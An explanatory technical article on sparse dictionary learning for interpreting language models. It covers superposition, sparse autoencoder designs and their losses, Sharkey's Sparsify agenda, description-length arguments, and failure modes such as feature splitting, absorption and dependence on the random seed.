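# Sparse dictionary learning as a programme for breaking neural networks into sparsely connected parts

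## What are features, dictionaries and normalisation?

Sparse dictionary learning describes data as combinations of a few elements from a large learned set, called a dictionary. For a neural network, the data are its activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. A language model computes thousands of these numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), and few of them mean much to a person individually. Researchers use the dictionary to rewrite them as a short list of active units, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable property of the text, such as being in French.

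Sparse dictionary learning is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides that work into three steps, which are breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do and how they interact, and testing the description. Dictionary learning is a way to do the first step. Researchers hope to rebuild a whole network from these parts, with few connections between them, so that a person could read the computation roughly as a programmer reads source code.

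### The residual stream

Nearly all of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, with $d$ entries (768 in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block moves information between tokens. Each of its heads computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, then uses them to take a weighted sum of linear projections of those tokens' vectors. The MLP block processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (these are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to $d$ entries. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the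 vector into a score for each possible next token.

Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Blocks read from it through linear projections and write to it by addition, so its contents at any depth are the embedding plus everything that earlier blocks wrote:

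$$x = e + \sum_{c} \Delta_c ,$$

where $e$ is the embedding (with a positional term in some models) and $\Delta_c$ is the output of component $c$. As Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, points out, the equation is exact, with no remainder. Now take a neuron that reads the stream along a direction $r$. Its input is $r \cdot x = r \cdot e + \sum_c r \cdot \Delta_c$, a sum with one entry for each earlier writer. If every writer were intelligible, one could simply look down the list and see where the neuron's input came from. (The formulas so far leave out normalisation, which spoils this a little.)

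An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers already contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their output.

### Features and superposition

Some neurons, the obvious candidates for intelligible parts, respond to one thing, but many respond to several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Moving to larger units does not help much, since attention heads are also polysemantic, and Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some representations span several layers. The residual stream has no natural single units, because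 rotating its whole vector space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would give a network with identical behaviour but different coordinates.

So the field looks for directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a property of the input, a *feature*, as a direction in activation space, and that the activation's extent along that direction gives the feature's strength. Word embeddings supplied the classic example: subtract the vector for "man" from the one for "king", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". In its strong form the hypothesis says that an activation is, to a good approximation, nothing but a weighted sum of feature directions,

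$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, \phi_i ,$$

while the weak form says only that some features work this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, find good support for the weak form, from simple linear classifiers that read off many properties and from experiments that change a model's behaviour by adding a single direction. They also list a fair number of counterexamples, among them features that interact nonlinearly, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Dictionary learning leans on something close to the strong form, because a weighted sum of directions is the only kind of description it can produce.

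A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. The *superposition* hypothesis is that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, since an active feature looks like faint activity in every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) examined when superposition is useful despite this interference. Tiny networks were trained to compress 20 synthetic features into 5 numbers and reconstruct them, with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) at the end. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarer, the networks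 stored more of them in overlapping directions, because rare features are seldom active together and the ReLU can remove small amounts of interference.

This can happen with just three features in a plane. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example; the names and numbers here are for illustration. Let "French" have the direction $(1, 0)$, "legal" $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and "verse" $(-0.5, -0.87)$. These are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, and the dot product of any two is $-0.5$. The stored vector for a text is the sum of the directions of its active features. The readout for a feature is the ReLU of the dot product between the stored vector and that feature's direction.

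| Active features (each at strength 1) | Stored vector | Dot products (French, legal, verse) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and legal | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| French, legal and verse | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, this simple reader recovers its strength perfectly, whatever that strength is. When two are active, it finds the right pair but at half their true strength. A better procedure could improve on this, because a vector lying between two of the directions is a positive mixture of those two in exactly one way. When all three are equally active, the directions cancel. No procedure can then distinguish a French contract in verse from a text with none of these features, so the code works to the extent that such texts are rare.

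That large language models store features like this is still a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of the toy models' behaviour would carry over. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because they can also occur without it. For example, if two features lie on perpendicular directions turned 45 degrees away from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features.

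Bricken and colleagues reach the same result another way. They consider a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the best achievable prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours a neuron that fires for two. The group had tried to train networks whose neurons would each respond to a single feature, by forcing very few neurons to be active at once. This obstacle led them to abandon that approach and decompose ordinary networks after training.

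### Dictionaries

The decomposition problem has a standard mathematical form. Given many activations $h$, find a matrix $D$ and, for each $h$, a vector $z$ such that

$$h \approx Dz, \qquad \text{with } z \text{ mostly zero.}$$

The columns of $D$ are the candidate directions, and there are usually far more of them than there are entries in $h$. The entries of $z$ specify which directions are active and how strongly. Without the requirement that most of these entries be zero, we could not single out one solution, because a matrix with more columns than rows allows infinitely many exact solutions.

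Dictionary learning came from neuroscience and signal processing. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field decomposed natural images into sparse combinations of learned elements and found that the elements resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Engineers, meanwhile, worked out how to represent a signal with a few entries from an oversized dictionary. Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to transformer language models in 2021, and more groups took it up after *Toy Models of Superposition* listed it as a remedy for superposition in September 2022. Lee Sharkey and Hoagy Cunningham, each with co-authors, reported early attempts, and in October 2023 Bricken and colleagues published a detailed study of a one-layer transformer.

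The work of 2022 and 2023 relied on the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer. Its encoder computes $z$ from the activation, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is one *latent*. A row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction along which the latent reads, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it writes when active, so $W_{\text{dec}}$ plays the part of $D$. The bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ absorbs whatever is common to all activations. The bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ sets how much evidence a latent needs before it switches on, and the ReLU holds it at exactly zero below that point, which filters out interference just as it did in the plane. Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average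 over a large body of text,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The squared error pushes the reconstruction towards the original. The other term adds up the sizes of the latents' activations and pushes them towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count doesn't change when an activation shrinks slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Designers usually fix the decoder columns at unit length. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening the columns to compensate.

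In the three-feature plane, a legal text at strength 2 has the stored vector $(-1, 1.73)$. A dictionary made of the three true directions can rebuild this vector with one latent at 2, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary of left, right, up and down arrows uses "left" at 1 and "up" at 1.73, for a penalty of $2.73\lambda$. Both rebuild the vector equally well, so only the penalty favours the true dictionary. The penalty also makes active latents systematically too small. With the true dictionary and a single active latent $z$, training minimises $(2 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the minimum is at $z = 2 - \lambda/2$ instead of 2. Several later designs avoid this shrinkage. One of them, the Top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input.

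Older dictionary methods search for the best $z$ separately for every $h$, which is slow. An SAE computes $z$ in a single pass, which let Bricken and colleagues train on 8 billion activations from an MLP block with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They also chose the SAE, despite it being the weaker method, because a thorough search might recover features that the network itself cannot extract, like the exact strengths in the table's two-feature row. An SAE is less likely to do this because its encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own MLP blocks.

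A latent is something the SAE has learned, and a feature is something the network is presumed to represent. The loss does not guarantee that latents match features, and in practice they match only partly. The loss also does not depend on what the network later does with the activation, so Bricken and colleagues could use each latent's effect on the model's output to check its meaning independently.

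### Normalisation

One piece of the transformer is still missing. A block does not read the residual stream directly; it reads a copy that a normalisation step has rescaled. The practice helps to keep training stable. *Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced the older of the two common forms, LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i - \mu)^2} .$$

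It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma_i$ and adds a learned bias $\beta_i$. (Implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid division by zero.) Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little, and left it out in their shorter version, RMSNorm:

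$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}.$$

In the experiments, the networks performed about as well and ran 7 to 64% faster. When the mean of $x$ is zero, the two divisions are identical.

Most of this machinery is harmless for interpretation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) works through the algebra. Subtracting the mean amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix $C$, with $1 - 1/d$ on the diagonal and $-1/d$ everywhere else. Applying the gains amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$. If the block that reads the result begins with weights $W$ and bias $b$, then

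$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,(W \Gamma C)\, x + (W\beta + b).$$

Both brackets contain only learned constants, so one can multiply them out once and store the results as the block's new weights and bias. $C$, $\Gamma$ and $\beta$ are then no longer needed as separate terms. Researchers call this folding. It is simpler for RMSNorm, which has no $C$.

The division by $\sigma(x)$ cannot be folded into the weights, because $\sigma$ is different for every token. It is also the only nonlinear step in LayerNorm. The vector $(5, 1, 3, 3)$ has mean 3 and standard deviation 1.41, so before gain and bias LayerNorm turns it into $(1.41, -1.41, 0, 0)$. Doubling the input to $(10, 2, 6, 6)$ gives the same output, whereas a linear map would have doubled it. Batch normalisation, an earlier technique, folds away completely because it uses a fixed mean and variance once training ends. *Transformers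 Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast.

For the neuron that reads along $r$, now with the constants folded into $r$ and the bias left aside, the sum over earlier writers becomes

$$\frac{r \cdot x}{\sigma(x)} = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)} \Big( r \cdot e + \sum_c r \cdot \Delta_c \Big).$$

The list of contributions remains, but every entry is now multiplied by a common factor. In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues describe this as a variable reweighting of the terms. The factor depends on $x$, and therefore on everything that earlier blocks have written at that token.

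## Why describe a network as sparsely connected parts?

In a large model, hundreds of thousands of earlier neurons can contribute to a later one. Nobody could read a list that long, even if every neuron on it stood for one recognisable thing. A readable account of the network therefore needs parts that are intelligible, and only a few earlier parts should contribute to each one.

### The Sparsify agenda

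In April 2024, Lee Sharkey, then at Apollo Research, set out a programme for getting both in a research agenda called *Sparsify*. It compares interpretability to reverse engineering software. An engineer with only the compiled program first runs a disassembler, which produces code without labels, then forms an idea of what the code does and checks that idea against the program. These correspond to the three steps for networks that Sharkey and colleagues later adopted, which Sharkey first called mathematical description, semantic description and validation. For example, if a latent supposedly stands for the gender of nouns, switching it off should leave the model unable to choose the right article. If the model still chooses correctly, either the label or the part is wrong, and the researcher goes back a step.

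Any description trades accuracy against length. A network's weights describe it perfectly, but listing them explains nothing. Sharkey applied this trade-off to both mathematical and verbal descriptions, so a method should need few mathematical objects and few words to say what they do. Neurons make the description too long because each polysemantic neuron needs a long label. The regions of activation space within which a ReLU network behaves linearly are worse, because there are vastly more of them than neurons. SAEs looked promising because their loss includes both sides of the trade-off, with the reconstruction error representing accuracy and the sparsity penalty representing length.

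The agenda had four research objectives, plus a fifth for applications such as safety tests that examine a model's internals. Sharkey thought a community of researchers might reach the first three within two years, but was very uncertain about this.

- **Better SAEs.** This meant better benchmarks, cheaper training and cures for known faults such as shrinkage. Top-k SAEs belong here. Sharkey also wanted a satisfactory way to decompose attention, and thought the next objective out of reach without one.
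- **Decompiled networks.** The plan was to train an SAE at every layer, then train further small networks to predict the latents at one layer from those at the layer before. The whole computation could then run on latents, with no return to the original neurons. Sharkey called the connecting networks transcoders, a name that later work mostly gave to dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input. Those transcoders, the replacement models built from them, and methods that train for few connections all serve this objective. So do attempts to remove normalisation.
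- **Abstraction.** Even a decompiled network might have too many parts to read, so researchers would look for groups of latents that work together across layers. Attribution graphs, which trace the active latents on one prompt, make a start on this, especially when researchers merge similar latents into one node.
- **Deep description.** Most labels for latents come from the text that activates them or from their effect on the output. Sharkey wanted labels that also drew on the descriptions of other latents, earlier and later, with repeated passes to refine them. Cammarata and colleagues had done something similar by hand in 2021, when they found that curve detectors in an image network also respond negatively to curves of the opposite orientation. Attribution graphs help here too, since they show which latents feed which.

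### What "sparse" can mean

People use "sparse" for three easily confused properties. *Activation sparsity* means that few latents are active on any one input, which SAE training rewards. A *sparse graph for one prompt* means that a few edges between active latents account for most of what the model does on that prompt, though the important edges may be quite different on another prompt. *Connection sparsity* means that each latent depends on few others, whatever the input.

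Connection sparsity matters for reading a network as source code. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried to train for something close to it in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. In a post introducing the paper, Lucy Farnik compares each node in the network's computation to a small Python function. One can work out what a function does if it takes five arguments, but hardly if it takes tens of thousands and uses them all. Jacob Drori, who later worked on the same problem, borrowed the comparison, using ten inputs and ten thousand. Activation sparsity does not make the larger function easy to understand. Perhaps only twenty of its arguments are nonzero in any one call, but the next call may use a different twenty, so a reader has to understand all ten thousand to know what the function does.

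A made-up example shows how the two can come apart. Suppose a network stores the numbers 0 to 99 with ten directions for the tens digit and ten more for the ones digit, all of unit length and perpendicular to one another. The vector for 46 is then "tens digit 4" plus "ones digit 6". A later latent, "even", reads along the sum of the directions for ones digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. At least two dictionaries can rebuild every stored vector exactly:

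| Dictionary | Latents | Active per number | Sparsity penalty | Connections into "even" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each number | 100 | 1 | 1.41λ | 50 |
| One latent for each digit in each place | 20 | 2 | 2λ | 5 |

On the prompt "46", the two dictionaries look equally simple, because in each a single edge explains why "even" is active. The edge comes from "46" in one and from "ones digit 6" in the other. Across all inputs, though, the dictionary with more activation sparsity needs ten times as many connections and obscures that only the last digit matters. SAE training would produce that dictionary, because one active latent at strength $\sqrt{2}$ incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two at strength 1.

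### From modular networks to short descriptions

The case for the programme rests on four premises: a network consists of parts with separate jobs, any one input uses only a few of them, a description in terms of these parts is short, and people can understand short descriptions.

Modularity is partly a working assumption. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi state a more general hypothesis, that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Farnik and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They measured how much each latent after an MLP block changes when each latent before it does, and found fewer large dependencies in trained language models than in the same architectures with random weights. This suggests that models learn a sparser computation. However, a commenter on Farnik's post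 pointed out that if training had only scaled down the MLP's output, every dependency would shrink and fewer would pass a fixed threshold, even though the computation would be no sparser. Farnik largely agreed that sparsity is tricky to measure here. The result is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, and it does not cover attention.

Farnik also offers an explicitly speculative argument. If no way of looking at a language model gives a graph with few connections, having a more capable AI interpret the model would not help, because the AI's explanation would be just as densely connected. This is a good reason to search for a sparse view, but it doesn't make one more likely to exist.

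The idea that each input uses few parts is easier to accept. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Sharkey gives the example of a model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The model should not need the part that stores this fact when it processes text about something else, so removing that part on such inputs should not change the output.

The main dispute in the comments under the 2024 agenda was whether sparse descriptions are short. One commenter objected that an SAE makes activity sparser but adds latents and increases error. With enough latents, exactly one could fire on each input, which would be as sparse as possible but explain nothing. And if some loss of accuracy is acceptable, one could shorten the description by simply training a smaller model.

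Sharkey replied that the description should compress the network together with its data, meaning everything the network does on every input. A dictionary with one latent per input fails by this standard because its description grows in proportion to the dataset. If the latents are reusable, a new text is often a new combination of parts already described, so it adds little to the description. A smaller model with the same ability would presumably pack more computation into superposition, so the description of what it does on the data would be about as long as for the larger model.

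Another commenter doubted that including the data changed much, since developers might train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which only multiplies the size by a constant. Sharkey answered that every token interacts with every weight, so the size of the full record depends on the number of tokens times the number of weights. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, that is $2 \times 10^{19}$ interactions.

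This makes the standard fairly easy to meet. Anyone with the network and the text can recompute the whole record, so the two together are already a far shorter description than the record itself. The commenter who had raised the one-latent-per-input objection made much the same point in terms of short computer programs. The commenter also asked what exactly counted as a "part", as "active" and as "compression", but Sharkey had no formal definition.

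Six months later, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, supplied one for activations. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend who has the SAE's decoder. The description length is the number of bits sent, which for each token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

where $L_0$ is the number of active latents, $B$ the bits needed for each one's strength and $D$ the size of the dictionary. An existing SAE for GPT-2 small has 25,000 latents, of which about 65 are active at a time. With 7 bits per strength, each token takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original numbers at the same precision takes 5,376. The comparison flatters the SAE somewhat, because it recovers only 93% of the variance. The friend also needs the decoder, some 19 million numbers, but at 8 bits each the saving pays for it after about 40,000 tokens.

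At the opposite extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Saying which latent is active takes 1,999 bits. They multiply this by the 7 bits for the latent's strength and report a total of 13,993, but their own formula adds the two, which gives 2,006. At 2,006 bits, this dictionary needs fewer bits than the original activations but more than the SAE. As in Sharkey's reply to the commenter, the main problem is the decoder, which needs a separate column for every text and isn't included in either total.

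Minimising description length can give a different answer from maximising sparsity. Suppose two properties each occur on 10% of inputs, independently, and their strengths are fixed, so the description only has to specify which latents are active. With one latent for each property, an average of 0.2 latents are active and the description takes 0.94 bits per input. Adding a third latent for the combination, so that no two latents are ever active together, lowers the average to 0.19 but lengthens the description to 0.95 bits. If each property still occurs on 10% of inputs but the two occur together on 8%, adding the third latent shortens the description from 0.94 to 0.69 bits.

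In an experiment on handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with equal reconstruction error. The SAE that gave the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset, while denser ones had latents that resembled small fragments and were harder to interpret. This is some evidence that short descriptions match what people find natural, though images of digits are very different from language.

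The formula does not count connections. For the numbers 0 to 99, it gives 13.6 bits to the dictionary with one latent per number and 22.6 to the one with a latent per digit, because it leaves out the fifty connections into "even". A description of the computation would have to include them. In a 2025 interview with Filan, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey similarly distinguished SAEs, which shorten the description of activations (the results of computation), from the newer approach of splitting up the weights, which works on the computation itself. Filan asked why that approach should aim for few parts per input, since a network that uses parts 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on another needs only three at a time but six in all. Sharkey answered that the total should be small too, and expected training over many inputs to favour shared parts.

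### Would a short description be readable?

A description can be much shorter than the record of everything a network does and still be far too long for a person to read. One commenter on the agenda argued that we should expect a full account of a 10-terabyte model to take about 10 terabytes, or ten million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might shorten it a hundredfold, to 100,000 books. Sharkey suggested that AI systems could do most of the reading and that many uses need only part of the account. Checking a model for deception might involve a tiny fraction of the network, whereas an interpretability method that stays reliable when developers train against it might require nearly all of it. The commenter agreed that AI help was plausible and probably necessary, but maintained that a sparse description could still be large in absolute terms. That seems right, and it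 makes the abstraction objective more important than it first appears.

Shortness is also not enough for understanding, since nobody can read a compressed file. Ayonrinde and colleagues add a condition called independent additivity, which requires the explanation of several active latents together to be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise a reader would have to consider combinations of latents, and 25,000 latents form over 300 million pairs. An SAE's decoder meets this condition for reconstructing activations, because it only adds directions, but the labels people attach to latents may not add up in the same way. Sharkey admitted in 2024 that there was no formal reason to expect sparsity to produce short semantic descriptions, although it appeared to work and the data presumably contained sparse features. Sharkey and colleagues later called sparsity a poor proxy for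 interpretability.

In 2024, the commenter who brought up *Moby-Dick* gave rough odds that ambitious interpretability of this kind would fully succeed: about 5% before AI greatly sped up the research, and perhaps 10% before AI made human researchers obsolete. Despite these odds, the commenter thought the work was a decent bet. Most of the tools for joining latents together did not exist at the time.

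By June 2025 Sharkey was less confident in dictionaries too. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* describes research based on them as entering a crisis, with too many unsolved anomalies. Sharkey still assumed that a network does not need all its mechanisms at once, and still wanted a short description of how it behaves over its training data, but now hoped to find the network's parts in its weights.

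## How well do sparse autoencoders find the parts?

By the time Sharkey turned to weights, researchers had spent nearly two years improving SAEs. To serve as the parts of a rebuilt network, latents should capture almost everything in an activation and divide it up as the network does. Newer SAEs reconstruct activations better than those from 2023. It is harder to tell whether they divide activations as the network does, and several experiments suggest that they often don't.

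### Repairs to the basic design

Researchers first fixed the shrinkage caused by the original L1 sparsity penalty. Gated SAEs, introduced in 2024, compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly, and apply the penalty only to the first computation. Shi and colleagues report that, at many places in a network, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as the original design for the same accuracy. Most of this gain came from better directions, and only a small part came from correcting the shrinkage. Raters who did not know which design had produced each latent found the two designs' latents about equally interpretable.

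Top-k SAEs also let designers set the number of active latents directly. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used them in 2024 to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. In very large dictionaries, up to 90% of latents were dead, meaning they never activated and so had little chance to learn. The group reduced this share to 7% by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training the dead latents to predict what the live ones had failed to reconstruct.

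A fixed $k$ gives a comma as many latents as a technical term. *BatchTopK* keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so only the average number is fixed. *JumpReLU* gets the same flexibility without comparing tokens, by learning a threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent. If $u_i$ is the encoder's output before the nonlinearity, then

$$z_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } u_i > \theta_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

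Values above the threshold pass through unchanged. The loss then penalises the number of active latents, $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$, instead of the sum of their values, so it does not push those values down. Because a count has no useful gradient, training uses an approximate gradient near the threshold. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used JumpReLU for an open collection of dictionaries covering every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, but replaced the plain count with a penalty on the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target.

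All these designs aim to rebuild the activation. Squared error gives the most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not the network makes much use of them. Braun and colleagues (2024) instead trained SAEs *end to end*, putting the reconstruction back into the model and penalising the change in its predicted probabilities. In one case, an ordinary SAE had used 593 latents around a single high-variance direction, though scrambling the activation along that direction barely changed the output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve both the output and the activations at later layers used two. At equal sparsity, end-to-end SAEs increased the model's loss by less than 45% of the increase caused by ordinary ones. But when training matched only the output, different random starts produced different latents, and the later layers computed the same output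 in a different way from the original model. This is a serious drawback when the goal is to understand how the original model computes its output. McDougall and colleagues compromise by training on reconstruction first, then briefly finetuning a few of the SAEs on a mixture of reconstruction and output matching.

### How much the reconstructions lose

The usual test is to replace a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. With reconstructions from Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent autoencoder, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

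Recent papers mostly report a different measure, *loss recovered*:

$$\frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}} .$$

The score is 1 if the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if it does no better than deleting the activation. This measure is rather generous. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page about one dictionary for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, lists a loss of 2.94 for the original model, 3.05 with the reconstruction and 12.44 with the activation set to zero, which gives a score of 0.99. But 12.44 is about what the model would get by guessing at random among its 256,000 tokens, so almost any sensible reconstruction scores well. Replacing the activation at this one layer raises the loss by 0.11, which means the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability on (geometric) average.

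Scores have since risen slightly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.995 for a ReLU SAE at the same layer, but that SAE uses about 1,290 active latents per token to describe a vector with 2,304 entries, which is hardly sparse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a JumpReLU SAE with 73,728 latents that recovered 85% of the variance at that layer with a more useful 160 active latents. McDougall and colleagues also found that residual-stream SAEs raise the loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs do, even though they lose a similar share of the variance. This is presumably because the stream carries everything earlier blocks wrote, whereas a block's output is only one addition to it.

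Larger dictionaries help, but with diminishing returns. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to published dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, in which the share of variance lost is

$$0.186 + 2.708\, D^{-0.317}$$

for $D$ latents. This gives 31% at 16,384 latents and 22% at a million. It never falls below 18.6%, although that floor is an extrapolation beyond any dictionary they measured.

The errors are also far from random. Engels and colleagues used a linear function to predict each error from the original activation. Averaged over the entries of the error vector, the $R^2$ was between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.95. Some of this predictability could come from simple shrinkage, since an SAE that returned exactly 90% of every activation would make perfectly predictable errors. But larger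 dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, and at a fixed number of active latents the unpredictable part of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew. Engels and colleagues suspect that activations include a dense component that a small number of latents cannot capture. Circuit diagrams made from dictionaries include what the dictionaries miss as separate error nodes.

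### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones. This *feature splitting* might reveal finer distinctions that the network makes, but it can also happen when there are none. Makelov and colleagues generated points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so the data had only two true features. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower total of error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two, for penalty weights up to about 7. They then studied GPT-2 small on sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something. The order of the two names has only two possible values, but the SAE spread it over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no evident theme.

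In *feature absorption*, a latent for a general property fails to activate on some inputs that have the property, because a more specific latent already represents it there. Suppose one direction stands for "starts with S" and a perpendicular one for "the word *short*", both at strength 1. On the token "short", the true dictionary uses two active latents, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If a unit vector halfway between the two replaces the "short" direction, one latent at strength 1.41 can reconstruct the activation perfectly for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$, as long as the "starts with S" latent stays off. Subtracting the "short" direction from that latent's encoder vector keeps it off. The latent still activates on "sun" and "seven", so anyone who looks only at its strongest examples will think it detects every word that starts with S.

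Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short". On that token, removing a latent for the word "short" lowered the model's output score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6 points. Removing any other latent changed it by no more than 0.5. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates rose with dictionary size and sparsity, reaching about 35%. These rates depend on hand-set thresholds and cover only spelling.

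*Matryoshka* SAEs are the main remedy. They order the latents and require the first few to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger set that includes those, and so on. Ghosh and colleagues' version has 16,384 latents and does this with the first 512, the first 1,536, and three larger sets. The early reconstructions can't use a later latent for "short", so an early latent for "starts with S" is still needed on that word. By one measure, this cut first-letter absorption in Gemma 2 2B from 0.49 to 0.05, but it also lowered explained variance by two percentage points. However, the designer imposes the hierarchy, and Matryoshka SAEs did no better than others on models of board games, where researchers know the true state of the board.

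Making dictionaries smaller is no solution either. With too few latents, an SAE merges features that tend to occur together, a fault called hedging.

### Dependence on seeds and training data

If SAEs found the network's own parts, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same parts. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. For smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M the figure was 42%, and even with nine seeds about 35% of latents appeared in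 only one SAE. Some of these were quite interpretable, such as a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run misses some interpretable latents.

Agreement depends a good deal on the SAE's design. It fell as dictionaries grew, and it was higher among SAEs with the old L1 penalty than among Top-k SAEs. Leask and colleagues had earlier found a close match for 94% of latents in small GPT-2 dictionaries with 3,072 latents, although they compared only decoder directions.

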